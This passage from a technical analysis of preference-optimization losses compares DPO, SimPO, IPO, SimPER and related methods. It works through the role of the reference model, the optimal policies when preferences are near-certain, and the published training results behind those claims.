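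The "only if" seems too strong. DPO substitutes β(δ_π* − δ_ref) for the reward difference, where π* is the KL-regularized optimum, and this equality holds whatever the sign of δ_π*. In the first section's example, three in four raters prefer y_w, the reference makes y_l 100 times as likely as y_w, and β = 1. The RLHF optimum and the policy that minimizes the DPO loss with unlimited data both leave y_l about 33 times as likely, so the two methods agree even though the resulting policy favors the response most raters rejected. The condition is useful for identifying when RLHF and DPO both rank pairs as raters do, but it doesn't determine whether the two are equivalent.

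The weak gradient does affect DPO in practice. Yang and colleagues show that the gradient weight keeps shrinking as the policy moves from δ_ref toward zero, so a training run of limited length may stop before the ranking changes. Any negative δ_ref creates this region between δ_ref and zero, even when the population optimum lies outside it.

Both groups prefer to repair the reference rather than remove it. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* replaces δ_ref with max(0, δ_ref), which gives the DPO loss when the reference gives the winner the higher probability and the plain loss otherwise. This isn't equivalent to DPO with any fixed reference, because the loss used for a pair depends on which response won. If raters split evenly on a pair and the reference's log-odds favor one response by 3, the optimal log-odds for that response are 1.5, halfway between the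 optima of DPO (3) and the plain loss (0).

Yang and colleagues subtract an extra margin of γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)). Their method, constrained preference optimization, is unrelated to Xu and colleagues' method, which is also abbreviated CPO. For a 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token under π_ref, 1/π_ref(y|x) is e^100, so the formula as printed would need an extremely small γ to give a usable margin.

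### How often each score ranks pairs correctly

The gap between relative and absolute scores was already large in 2024. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4, and measured the rankings from both scores on its validation set.

| β | Mistral: DPO reward | Mistral: policy probability | Tulu 2: DPO reward | Tulu 2: policy probability |
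|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | – | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The DPO reward ranks about three quarters of pairs correctly at every β, while the policy's probability ranks fewer than half correctly at β = 0.1 and about 70% at β = 0.005. This fits the role of β in the formula for the optimum, but it is weaker support for the generation-score argument, because a model can rank given responses well and still write badly. At β = 0.005, the Tulu model ranked pairs most accurately by probability, but its output degenerated.

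Length probably explains part of the low accuracy, since preferred responses tend to be longer. Chen and colleagues tested four public chat models on a different dataset, the Alpaca Farm validation set. The models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by total log-probability and 53% to 54% by average log-probability.

In 2026, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* scored UltraFeedback's training pairs with a Llama 3 model that had already been trained with SimPO. The model still gave the rejected response the higher total log-probability in about 45% of pairs. The response that SimPO's score favors is therefore often not the one the model is more likely to sample. This doesn't mean that the training failed, because SimPO trains the average log-probability per token rather than the total.

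In *AgenticGen* (2026), a system for generating video advertisements, the preferred response in each pair is the one associated with better business results. The supervised model's likelihood ranked 50.2% of pairs correctly, and the DPO model's implicit reward ranked 57.4% correctly. Both the model and the scoring rule differ between these results, so they don't show how well the DPO model's own likelihood would rank the pairs. The 50.2% figure suggests that a supervised model's likelihood carries almost no information about which advertisement will do better.

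### What the reference subtracts

Log-likelihood depends on many things besides quality, and length is the easiest of these to measure. Meng and colleagues computed the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for a model trained with SimPO's loss but without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO has no explicit length correction either, but dividing by the reference's probability removes much of the effect. Some remains, since DPO's correlation is well above the supervised model's, while SimPO's is close to it. The correlation doesn't measure how long a model's responses are, and DPO's were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

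Wording matters as well. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The preferred response gives the right answer, Canberra, in an unusual phrasing, and the rejected response says Sydney in an ordinary one. We can split the probability of each response in two:

π(y|x) = (probability of the answer) × (probability of this wording, given the answer)

Suppose the policy answers Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney 10%. It uses the preferred response's unusual wording for one Canberra answer in 100,000, and the rejected response's ordinary wording for one Sydney answer in 10. The preferred response then has a probability of 0.000009 and the rejected one 0.01. With β = 1, the plain margin is −7.0, which gives the preferred response less than a 0.1% chance of being chosen over the rejected one, even though the policy already answers Canberra nine times as often as Sydney.

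Now let the reference have the same wording habits but answer Canberra only 60% of the time. The wording terms cancel in the DPO margin, leaving

log(0.9/0.6) − log(0.1/0.4) = log 6, or about 1.8

This implies an 86% chance that the right answer wins. DPO therefore gives the pair a small weight (0.14), while the plain loss gives it nearly the maximum. The policy could satisfy the plain loss by making Sydney very rare, which would do no harm here. But it could also do so by making the unusual phrasing about 1,000 times as common, and the loss doesn't favor either change.

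An answer with many paraphrases has the same problem even if none of them is unusual. If the model splits the right answer's probability equally among 1,000 wordings, each wording's log-probability is 6.9 lower than the answer's. This lowers the plain score of any single response, even though the answer's total probability is unchanged. A reference model that splits the probability in the same way cancels this effect too, provided preference training hasn't much changed how the model words its answers.

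However, a supervised reference removes the model's factual mistakes from the score along with its wording habits, while a uniform reference leaves both in. Suppose both responses use ordinary wordings, each with probability 0.1, and the reference answers Canberra 10% of the time and Sydney 90%. If training moves the policy to 30% Canberra and 70% Sydney, the DPO margin is log 3 − log(0.7/0.9), or about 1.35. The pair then counts as correctly ranked under DPO, even though the policy still usually answers Sydney. The plain margin is −0.85, so the plain loss gives the pair a weight of 0.70, compared with 0.21 under DPO.

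## The optimum when preferences are nearly certain

Nearly everyone who knows the capital of Australia would prefer the answer "Canberra" to "Sydney". As preferences get this one-sided, the reference, β and the entropy bonus all lose their influence on the optimum. This is a problem for describing the plain loss as reward plus entropy, because all the preferences in a typical dataset look certain.

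### One pair of responses

Suppose a share p of raters prefers y_w to y_l. With unlimited data, the average plain loss on the pair is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m), where m = β log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x))

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p, which is zero at m = log(p/(1 − p)). The optimal ratio is therefore

π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

and DPO multiplies this by the reference's own ratio. The last column of the table assumes a reference that makes y_l 100 times as likely as y_w.

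| p | β | Optimal ratio, plain loss | Optimal ratio, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 3.5 × 10^7 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.0 × 10^19 | 9.0 × 10^17 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 0.1 | infinite | infinite |

At p = 1 the derivative is σ(m) − 1, which is negative for every finite m, so a larger ratio always lowers the loss. The optimal ratio is therefore infinite, and it stays infinite under any reference that gives both responses a positive probability, because such a reference only scales the ratio by a finite positive factor.

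Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, make this argument about DPO in terms of the reward. If y_w always wins, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and the KL-regularized optimum then gives y_l a probability of zero however heavily the objective weights the penalty. (They write τ for β.)

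The KL penalty can't prevent this because it is bounded, while the reward gap can grow until it exceeds that bound. A policy that always answers y_w has a KL divergence of −log π_ref(y_w|x) from the reference. If the reference gives y_w a probability of 1%, the penalty for this policy is 4.6β, however large the reward gap becomes. With a uniform reference over N responses, the maximum penalty is β log N, which is also the maximum value of an entropy bonus.

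Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how RLHF and DPO convert preferences into rewards. They define a family of objectives to maximize, each the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) minus a KL penalty, where Ψ is any function that never decreases. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). This function has no upper limit, and it increases by 0.41 when q rises from 50% to 60% but by 2.3 when q rises from 99% to 99.9%.

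Their worked example has two responses and a uniform reference. A uniform reference makes the DPO loss the same as the plain loss, so the example also covers the reference-free case. The earlier limits for large β (the reference for DPO, the uniform distribution for the plain loss) assume finite rewards, so neither holds at p = 1.

### Why one label per pair looks like certainty

Most datasets contain one label per pair. If 80% of raters would prefer y_w, that label still favors y_l 20% of the time. Whichever response the label favors, its observed preference rate is 100%, so the loss on that pair is the same as if all raters agreed. For one in five such pairs, the optimal ratio is therefore infinite in favor of the response that most raters like less.

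Extra labels help slowly. With the same 80% preference, three raters agree unanimously 52% of the time, five raters 33% and ten raters 11%.

Hu and colleagues point out that their proof of DPO's large-β limit does not cover datasets with two responses and one label per prompt, because the observed preference probabilities in those datasets are all 0 or 1.

A network can recover some of the lost uncertainty by pooling similar prompts. Suppose 100 prompts are so alike that the model has to treat them identically, and 80 of the labels favor the concise answer over the long one. The optimal ratio is then 4^(1/β), the same as for a single prompt with 100 raters split 80 to 20. But a large network can lose this protection if it learns to tell the prompts apart and fit each label separately.

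Classic RLHF has another safeguard in its reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models usually underfit labels of 0 and 1, partly because engineers regularize them, so the learned reward gap stays finite. If the gap is 3, for example, maximizing reward plus β times entropy gives odds of 20 to 1 for the preferred response at β = 1 and 1.35 to 1 at β = 10, so β again controls the policy. DPO and the plain loss lack this safeguard because they don't train a separate reward model.

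### When every pair has been compared

Suppose the data contain three comparisons between responses: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. The plain loss is then the sum of three terms, the first of which is log(1 + (π(B|x)/π(A|x))^β). All three terms approach zero as the ratio of B's probability to A's and the ratio of C's to B's approach zero. The loss stays above zero for any policy that gives every response a positive probability, but in the limit the policy always answers A.

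In the earlier example, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the maximum-entropy optimum was 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If we replace the true preference shares with one verdict per pair, and each verdict goes to the majority's choice, the optimum becomes 1, 0 and 0 for every β. The policy's entropy falls to zero, so the entropy bonus has no effect on the result.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with DPO on a policy that stores one adjustable number for each of three responses. They trained it for 18,000 steps on the same three verdicts and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. The policy converged to always giving the top response at every value of β they tried.

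The optimum can be finite even when each pair has only a single verdict. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the optimum is an even split, as with the cyclic preferences discussed earlier. In general, a finite and unique optimum exists exactly when a chain of wins leads from any response to any other. If some group of responses beats at least one outsider and never loses to any, raising the whole group's probability relative to the others always lowers the loss, so no finite optimum exists. Data with one pair and one label per prompt never satisfy the chain condition.

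Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also argue that a single near-certain preference can mislead DPO about which response is best. They test four responses with a uniform reference. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third 75% of the time. They report that DPO chose the first response at β = 0.1, and they attribute this to the 99% preference.

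This explanation doesn't seem right. If every pair is compared equally often, the optimum of the logistic loss reproduces each response's total win rate, summed over its three opponents. That total is 2.25 for the fourth response and 1.49 for the first, so the optimum ranks the fourth response highest at every β. Something else in the setup, such as uneven sampling of pairs, would have to explain the result.

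### When some responses are never compared

Raters of text compare only a few of the possible responses to each prompt. Suppose y_w always beats y_l, β = 1, and the policy can also give a third response that no rater has seen.

| Policy | y_w | y_l | Unseen response | Plain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually gives the winner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Almost always gives the unseen response | 10^(−6) | 10^(−12) | almost 1 | 0.000001 |

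The second policy almost never gives the response that raters preferred, yet its loss is about 100,000 times lower. Among policies that give y_w and y_l positive probability, the loss has no minimum. The loss can approach zero as the policy moves toward always giving y_w or toward always giving the unseen response.

Disagreement among raters makes the optimal ratio finite but doesn't fix the absolute probabilities. At p = 0.9, a policy that gives the two responses 0.9 and 0.1 has the same loss as one that gives them 9 × 10^(−10) and 10^(−10). Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They add that the gradient fades once the gap between the two log-probabilities is large, so training on this loss doesn't restore probabilities that have fallen together.

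Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a missing part of the DPO loss. They split the population loss into two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how far its win rate is above or below one half. The second is a regularizer that compares the policy with the reference on every pair of responses, without using preference labels. Training on labeled pairs keeps only the part of the regularizer that covers those pairs. If one restores the rest and an optimum exists, π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the same constant for every unseen response.

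Computing the full regularizer would require summing over all possible text, so the method groups the unseen responses into a single "hyper response". One version also treats every comparison between a labeled response and the hyper response as a tie. A tie counts as half a win in each direction, so chains of wins connect every response to every other, and a finite optimum exists.

For example, suppose A always beats B, C is unseen, and the three pairs are equally common. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the optimum gives A 59%, C 28% and B 13%. This looks reasonable for three responses, but text has far more. If there are N possible strings and C stands for all the unseen ones, the uniform reference gives C nearly all the probability, and the same calculation gives A only about 2.1/N. The repair therefore needs a reference that already makes sensible text likely.

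Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, propose a narrower fix that penalizes changes in the total probability of the compared pair. In their example, a model starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for A, B and C, and the only label ranks B above A. If training lowers the probabilities of both A and B, C's probability must rise, even though the label doesn't cover C. If the total for A and B stays at 0.7, C stays at 0.3.

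When the label is certain, the optimum still approaches 0 for A and 0.7 for B, so the penalty fixes the pair's total but doesn't limit the ratio between A and B. Im and colleagues apply the penalty to SimPO as well as DPO, but it measures the change in the total from the reference model, so SimPO with this penalty is no longer reference-free. They also use length-normalized probabilities for stability, and keeping the sum of the normalized probabilities constant doesn't exactly preserve the probability of unseen responses.

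### The starting model as an unstated prior

Since these solutions all have the same loss, the result depends on how training moves the policy. The simplest case is a softmax table, a policy that stores a separate number (a logit) for each response and gives the response a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The plain loss on A and B depends only on the difference between their logits, so gradient descent raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged.

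Suppose A, B and C start with probabilities 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95, 90% of raters prefer A to B, and β = 1. The plain loss is minimized when A is 9 times as likely as B. A starts one quarter as likely as B, so the ratio has to rise by a factor of 36. Gradient descent multiplies A's weight by 6 and divides B's by 6. After normalization, the probabilities are about 0.059, 0.007 and 0.934. With the starting model as the reference, the DPO loss is minimized when the ratio has risen by a factor of only 9. Gradient descent then multiplies A's weight by 3 and divides B's by 3, and the probabilities end at about 0.030, 0.013 and 0.956.

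With a uniform reference, the optimal policy maximizes reward plus entropy. If C's reward lies halfway between those of A and B, that policy gives A 69%, B 8% and C 23%. The plain loss instead left C at 93% because C started at 95%.

Under the same assumption about C's reward, DPO's result is exactly the KL-regularized optimum. The plain result is also a KL-regularized optimum with the starting model as the reference, but for a reward gap of 3.58 between A and B instead of 2.20. The difference, log 4, cancels the starting model's preference for B. So the plain loss removes the reference's influence on the odds between compared responses, but everything else still comes from the starting model, which is in effect a prior that doesn't appear in the formula.

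When A always wins, training eventually overrides this prior. A's logit keeps rising, so A's probability approaches one and C's approaches zero. In the example, A reaches 50% when it is about 2,300 times as likely as B. For text, this would take far too long. If A and B both start at e^(−100), A reaches 50% only when it is e^200 times as likely as B. With β = 0.1, the gradient weight on the pair would by then be about two in a billion.

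Because training stops before the limit, β still matters in practice. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, one is always preferred, and training runs in small steps for a total time of 1,000 (the number of steps times the learning rate). The log-ratio then reaches 29 at β = 0.1, 7.6 at β = 1 and 1.2 at β = 10. A larger β slows the ratio's growth but doesn't change its limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that rescales small gradients, which probably explains why their DPO policies became deterministic at every β within 18,000 steps.

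### Shared parameters

Language models don't have a separate logit for each response. The same parameters determine the probability of every string, so a step that raises A's probability relative to B's also changes C's. To first order, a step on the pair changes log π(y|x) in proportion to

∇log π(y|x) · (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. A response whose gradient resembles the winner's tends to gain, and one whose gradient resembles the loser's tends to fall. The winner itself becomes less likely if its gradient has a larger dot product with the loser's gradient than with itself. This can happen when the two responses have many tokens in common.

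Changing the softmax table so that C's logit moves together with A's or with B's, as if the two shared a parameter, shows how much this can matter. Everything else stays the same, and each cell lists the final probabilities of A, B and C.

| C's logit | Plain loss | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 0.059, 0.007, 0.934 | 0.030, 0.013, 0.956 |
| Moves with A's | 0.010, 0.001, 0.988 | 0.010, 0.005, 0.985 |
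| Moves with B's | 0.267, 0.030, 0.704 | 0.083, 0.037, 0.880 |

All policies in a column have the same ratio of A to B and therefore the same loss. But under the plain loss, A's final probability ranges from 1% to 27%. In the middle row, almost all the probability removed from B goes to C, though no rater has compared C with anything.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) treats early stopping as a limit on how far a network's parameters move from their initial values. This is a weaker guarantee than the table gives, because a small change in the parameters can greatly change the probability of a particular response.

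### IPO's squared loss

To handle nearly certain preferences, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues set Ψ to the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. The resulting method, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the policy's average win rate against the distribution that generated the data, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference. Because a win rate can't exceed 1, the penalty still constrains the policy when preferences are nearly certain. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(w(y)/τ), where w(y) is the win rate of response y.

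If two responses are equally common and one always beats the other, their win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, because each response ties with itself. Under a uniform reference, the optimal probability of the winning response is σ(1/(2τ)). This is 0.99 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10, so increasing τ moves the optimal policy toward uniform even though the preference is certain.

The loss for training on pairs is

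( log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2τ) )²

The target is 1/(2τ) because each preference label enters the calculation twice, once as a win with a target of 1/τ and once as a loss with a target of 0. With a uniform reference, the reference model's log-ratio is zero, so the policy's optimal log-ratio is 1/(2τ). If a share p of the labels favors one response, its optimal log-ratio is (2p − 1)/(2τ), which never exceeds 1/(2τ).

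Agarwal and colleagues compared the logistic and squared losses on a summarization model with 770 million parameters. They trained the model with each loss twice, once with the supervised model as the reference and once with a uniform reference. At the end of training, the average log-ratio was about 73 for both logistic versions but only 4.7 and 4.9 for the squared ones. At their β of 0.1, a log-ratio of 73 implies 99.9% certainty about the winner. The choice of reference hardly affected these figures, as expected when the labels look certain. The squared versions still overshot their target, which was 2 at the reported setting.

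With a uniform reference, length alone can start a pair above IPO's target, whereas with a supervised reference every pair starts at a difference of zero and has to rise to the target. For the earlier pair, with a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 120, the log-ratio starts at +20. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training makes the preferred response less likely relative to the rejected one.

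The number of junk strings is also a problem. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the optimal policy makes a good response at most e^(1/τ) times as likely as a junk string. For this factor to match the number of strings in the earlier example, e^1037, τ would have to be below 0.001. The target log-ratio for every labeled pair would then exceed 500.

Using a squared loss doesn't determine the probabilities of unseen responses either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of which is never compared with the others, and show that infinitely many policies achieve the lowest possible loss. Their proof of a unique optimum assumes that the data cover every response to which the reference policy gives positive probability.

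### Soft labels

Another way to avoid false certainty is to record how strongly raters prefer the winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label p̂ as an estimate of the true preference probability, which could come from a vote among several raters or from a model's scores. Conservative DPO, an earlier method, uses the soft label as a weight:

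−p̂ log σ(m) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−m)

This loss is the population loss from the start of the section with p̂ in place of p, and m is the DPO margin. Under a uniform reference, the optimal ratio is (p̂/(1 − p̂))^(1/β), which is finite whenever p̂ is below 1, so β again controls how large the ratio is. Soft labels help only if they measure actual disagreement, and five raters who happen to agree still produce a label of 1.

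*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses a simulation to criticize conservative DPO. The simulation had 100 actions, with a reward that depended linearly on the action's position. The training data clustered around two positions, one in a region of low reward. Conservative DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy's most likely action had a low reward.

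The reference seems to cause this failure. The simulation multiplies the data distribution by the exponential of the learned reward, so a peak in the data can outweigh a difference in reward. With a uniform reference and the same learned reward, the policy's most likely action would be the one with the highest reward. Binary labels avoid the problem in the simulation by exaggerating the reward differences, and a smaller β would have the same effect.

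The paper's own method multiplies the DPO margin by 2p̂ − 1, so a label of 0.7 reduces the margin to 40% of its size and a label of 0.5 removes the pair from the loss. This reduces the influence of doubtful pairs, but it doesn't make the optimum finite. For any label above 0.5, a larger ratio still lowers the loss, as it does in DPO with a label of 1 and a smaller β.

### Margins and supervised terms

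SimPO's target margin γ doesn't bound the ratio. As shown earlier, the margin isn't equivalent to a reference, and when one response always wins, the loss −log σ(m − γ) falls with every increase in m. A positive margin also keeps the gradient larger as m grows. At m = 5, the gradient weight is 0.018 with γ = 1 and 0.007 without a margin.

CPO's supervised term, −log π(y_w|x), fixes the absolute probabilities. In the earlier table, it adds 0.105 to the loss of the policy that usually gives the winner and 13.8 to the loss of the policy that almost never does. But the combined loss approaches zero only as the winner's probability approaches one, so with one pair per prompt, the optimal policy always gives the recorded winner. The term therefore keeps the policy from favoring unseen responses but doesn't prevent it from collapsing onto a single response.

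A supervised term can keep the ratio finite if it covers more than the winning responses. Agarwal and colleagues describe a general version of this term, the cross-entropy between a reasonable policy and the policy being trained, and say that it keeps training from degenerating when the data cover few responses. Suppose there are two responses, one always wins, and β = 1. If we add the cross-entropy from a uniform distribution over both responses, with a weight of 1, the optimum gives the winner a probability of 75%, compared with 100% if we add CPO's term instead.

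For text, this cross-entropy needs example texts, and samples from a uniform distribution would be gibberish. SLiC-HF, which Agarwal and colleagues include in their comparison, uses the supervised model's distribution instead. Its preference term has no reference, but its regularizer still depends on the supervised model.

### SimPER's bounded objective

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, remove the logistic function, β and the margin along with the reference. Their loss is

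L_SimPER = −P(y_w|x) + P(y_l|x)

where P(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as in ORPO. Each P lies between 0 and 1, so the loss can't go below −1 or above 1.

SimPER's loss is bounded, but its optimum is still an extreme policy. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when P(y_w|x) = 1 and P(y_l|x) = 0, so the policy always writes the winner. If raters disagree and a share p prefers y_1 to y_2, the average loss is −(2p − 1)(P(y_1|x) − P(y_2|x)), which is lowest at the same extreme for any p above one half. With a 51% majority, the plain loss at β = 1 would give the two responses odds of 51 to 49, while SimPER would give the more popular one all the probability.

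Xiao and colleagues relate the loss to total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. If a prompt has one recorded winner, y_w, the distance between the policy and a policy that always writes y_w is 1 − π(y_w|x). Minimizing that distance also puts all the probability on y_w.

SimPER does depend on absolute probabilities. If the responses in the earlier table have one token each, its loss is −0.8 for the policy that usually gives the winner and almost zero for the policy that almost always gives the unseen response. The plain loss is instead lower for the second policy.

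The gradient raises the winner's average log-probability with weight P(y_w|x) and lowers the loser's with weight P(y_l|x). If both start at −1 nat per token, both weights are 0.37. Once the loser has fallen to −5, its weight is 0.007, so training mostly stops pushing it down. The logistic losses, by contrast, always give the two responses equal and opposite weights.

The paper's explanation of why this helps is less convincing. It argues that DPO divides the rejected response's gradient by its probability, so the gradient becomes very large as that probability approaches zero. But in a softmax model, the gradient of a probability contains the probability itself as a factor, which cancels the division. In SimPER, nothing cancels this factor, so unlikely responses have small gradients.

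When Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell less under SimPER than under any of the SimPO settings they tried, but it still fell. SimPER's loss directly rewards a higher likelihood for these responses, so the decline probably comes from parameters they share with the rejected ones.

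## Training experiments on fixed preference data

Shared parameters and early stopping can leave a trained network far from its population optimum, so the practical effect of removing the reference can only be measured in training runs. The most direct test changes the reference but keeps the same starting model, data and form of the loss.

### Changing only the reference

Liu and colleagues ran this test in 2024, starting from a supervised Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on UltraFeedback for three epochs and selected checkpoints by validation loss. In this dataset, the preferred response is the one GPT-4 scored highest out of four, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which estimates and removes the GPT-4 judge's bias toward longer answers. The table shows the best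 score over β for each reference.

| Reference | Best β | Score | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 7.57 | 205 |
| None (plain reference-free loss) | 100 | 12.84 | 745 |
| Supervised model, without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 389 |
| Supervised model (ordinary DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25 | 359 |
| The same model after DPO | 1 | 16.75 | not reported |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.01 | 15.37 | not reported |
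| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 1 | 20.25 | not reported |

The prompt-free reference measures how likely a response is without regard to the prompt. By Bayes' theorem, dividing the response's probability given the prompt by this likelihood rewards responses that make the prompt easier to guess.

The plain loss improved on the supervised model but scored 3.4 points below DPO. If we treat each of the 804 test prompts as a win or loss, the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points, so the gap is probably real. DPO scored between 13.29 and 16.25 at four of the five β values tested and fell below the plain loss only at β = 0.005 (12.36), so its lead doesn't depend on a single setting. The 0.8-point gap between the plain loss and the prompt-free reference is too small to interpret.

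The choice of reference model mattered as much as whether one was used at all. With Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as the reference, the trained Mistral model scored 20.25, close to the reference's own 20.55. But the same reference lowered a Tulu 2 model's score from 8.50 to 7.85. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model being trained, and the two Mistral models share a base model.

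### Why the plain loss needed a large β

Liu and colleagues suggest that the plain loss needs a β of 100 because higher entropy helps prevent degenerate text. The derivation gives little support for this explanation, since the entropy optimum at such a large β is itself close to random text.

The gradient provides a better explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it. With β = 100, once the preferred response is 0.1 nats more likely than the rejected one, the margin is 10 and the pair's gradient weight falls to about 1 in 22,000, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. With β = 0.01, the weight wouldn't fall to 5% until the preferred response was almost 300 nats more likely. A large β therefore limits how far training separates the two responses, which replaces part of what the reference does in DPO.

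This would also explain why the plain loss scored lower than DPO at its best β even though it ranked more pairs correctly by probability (69.7% against 60.5%). At β = 100, nearly all the gradient comes from pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. DPO at β = 0.005 reached almost the same accuracy (70.4%) and score (12.36) as the plain loss. Changing the policy enough to reverse so many rankings may harm its writing under either loss, although two runs are weak evidence.

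### The end-of-sequence token

Models trained with the plain loss wrote answers about twice as long as DPO's. To find out why, Liu and colleagues measured the average log-probability of the end-of-sequence token and how much it differed between preferred and rejected responses.

DPO produced a larger difference in the end-of-sequence token's probability between preferred and rejected responses than the plain loss did. The plain loss gave the token more extreme probabilities overall, which made the model less likely to stop in general but taught it less about which responses should end where they do. Liu and colleagues conclude that the KL constraint helps stabilize the model. They averaged these figures over several values of β, so the comparison mixes well-tuned and badly tuned runs.

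DPO has a milder version of the problem. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, DPO lowered the end token's probability the most. A smaller β lowered it further and generally made outputs longer.

Both the entropy objective and the gradient predict this direction. The objective's optimum favors long outputs. As for the gradient, at β = 100 the plain loss gives almost all its weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, often because the preferred response is longer, so the model learns mostly from examples in which the longer response was preferred.

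The prompt-free reference also assigns lower probability to long responses, so it cancels much of the length effect. With this reference, outputs averaged 389 in length, close to DPO's 359. Controlling length may therefore not require a reference conditioned on the prompt, although the change in β from 100 to 0.01 could also have affected length.

### SimPO's margin and learning rate

A low learning rate can also keep a policy near its starting point. Çağatan and Akgün used SimPO to train Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They tried margins of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 at a learning rate of 1e-6, which works for DPO. Every run overoptimized, with the model improving on its training objective while its summaries got worse. The log-probabilities of the training responses fell sharply, and larger margins worsened the drop. At a learning rate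 of 2e-7, with margins from 0 to 1, SimPO trained well, and a suitable margin helped.

The run with γ = 0 also failed at the higher rate, so the margin can't be the original cause. The lack of a reference model is the obvious candidate, but SimPO also normalizes by length, and the experiment didn't include a length-normalized DPO run at the same rates to separate the effects of the two changes.

Larger models don't show the same need for a low learning rate. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tuned DPO and SimPO separately on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. SimPO's best learning rate was equal to DPO's in two settings and higher in the other two. It was 1e-6 in three of the four. Çağatan and Akgün themselves expect weaker models and easier tasks to make overoptimization more likely.

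They also tracked the reference model's log-ratio, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)), while training Pythia-1B with DPO, and found that its batch average stayed within a narrow range. They take this to suggest that, on fixed data, the reference may mainly supply a bounded margin, as SimPO's γ does, rather than control the whole distribution.

A batch average is weak evidence for that reading. Averaging over 64 independent pairs, for example, shrinks the spread by a factor of eight, so individual pairs could still differ widely. The reference log-ratio can also have the opposite sign to SimPO's margin. The margin makes every pair harder to satisfy, but a DPO reference makes a pair easier when it ranks the pair wrongly, as Liu and colleagues' supervised model did for more than half of its pairs. A better test would be to replace every pair's reference log-ratio with the average and check whether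 DPO still works.

### AlphaDPO's adaptive margin

AlphaDPO keeps SimPO's length-normalized score but gives each pair its own margin. As training raises a pair's DPO margin relative to other pairs, AlphaDPO raises the target for that pair, with a strength set by α. At α = 0 the method is SimPO. Wu and colleagues compared the methods on instruction-tuned models, using pairs of model-generated responses ranked by a reward model. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

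| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.0 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, stronger reward model | 24.0 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7 | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 |

AlphaDPO beat DPO by 3 to 12 points and SimPO by 1 to 3.1 points. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 3 points over the best baseline, but the best baseline was always SimPO, and the gains over SimPO in the table average 2.25 points.

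Not counting the learning rate, DPO had three settings to choose from, while SimPO and AlphaDPO had 24 each. With four learning rates, that makes 12 possible runs for DPO and 96 for each of the others. If equally good runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 96 will beat the best of 12 by about 0.9 points on average, just by chance. This could account for a small part of the lead over DPO.

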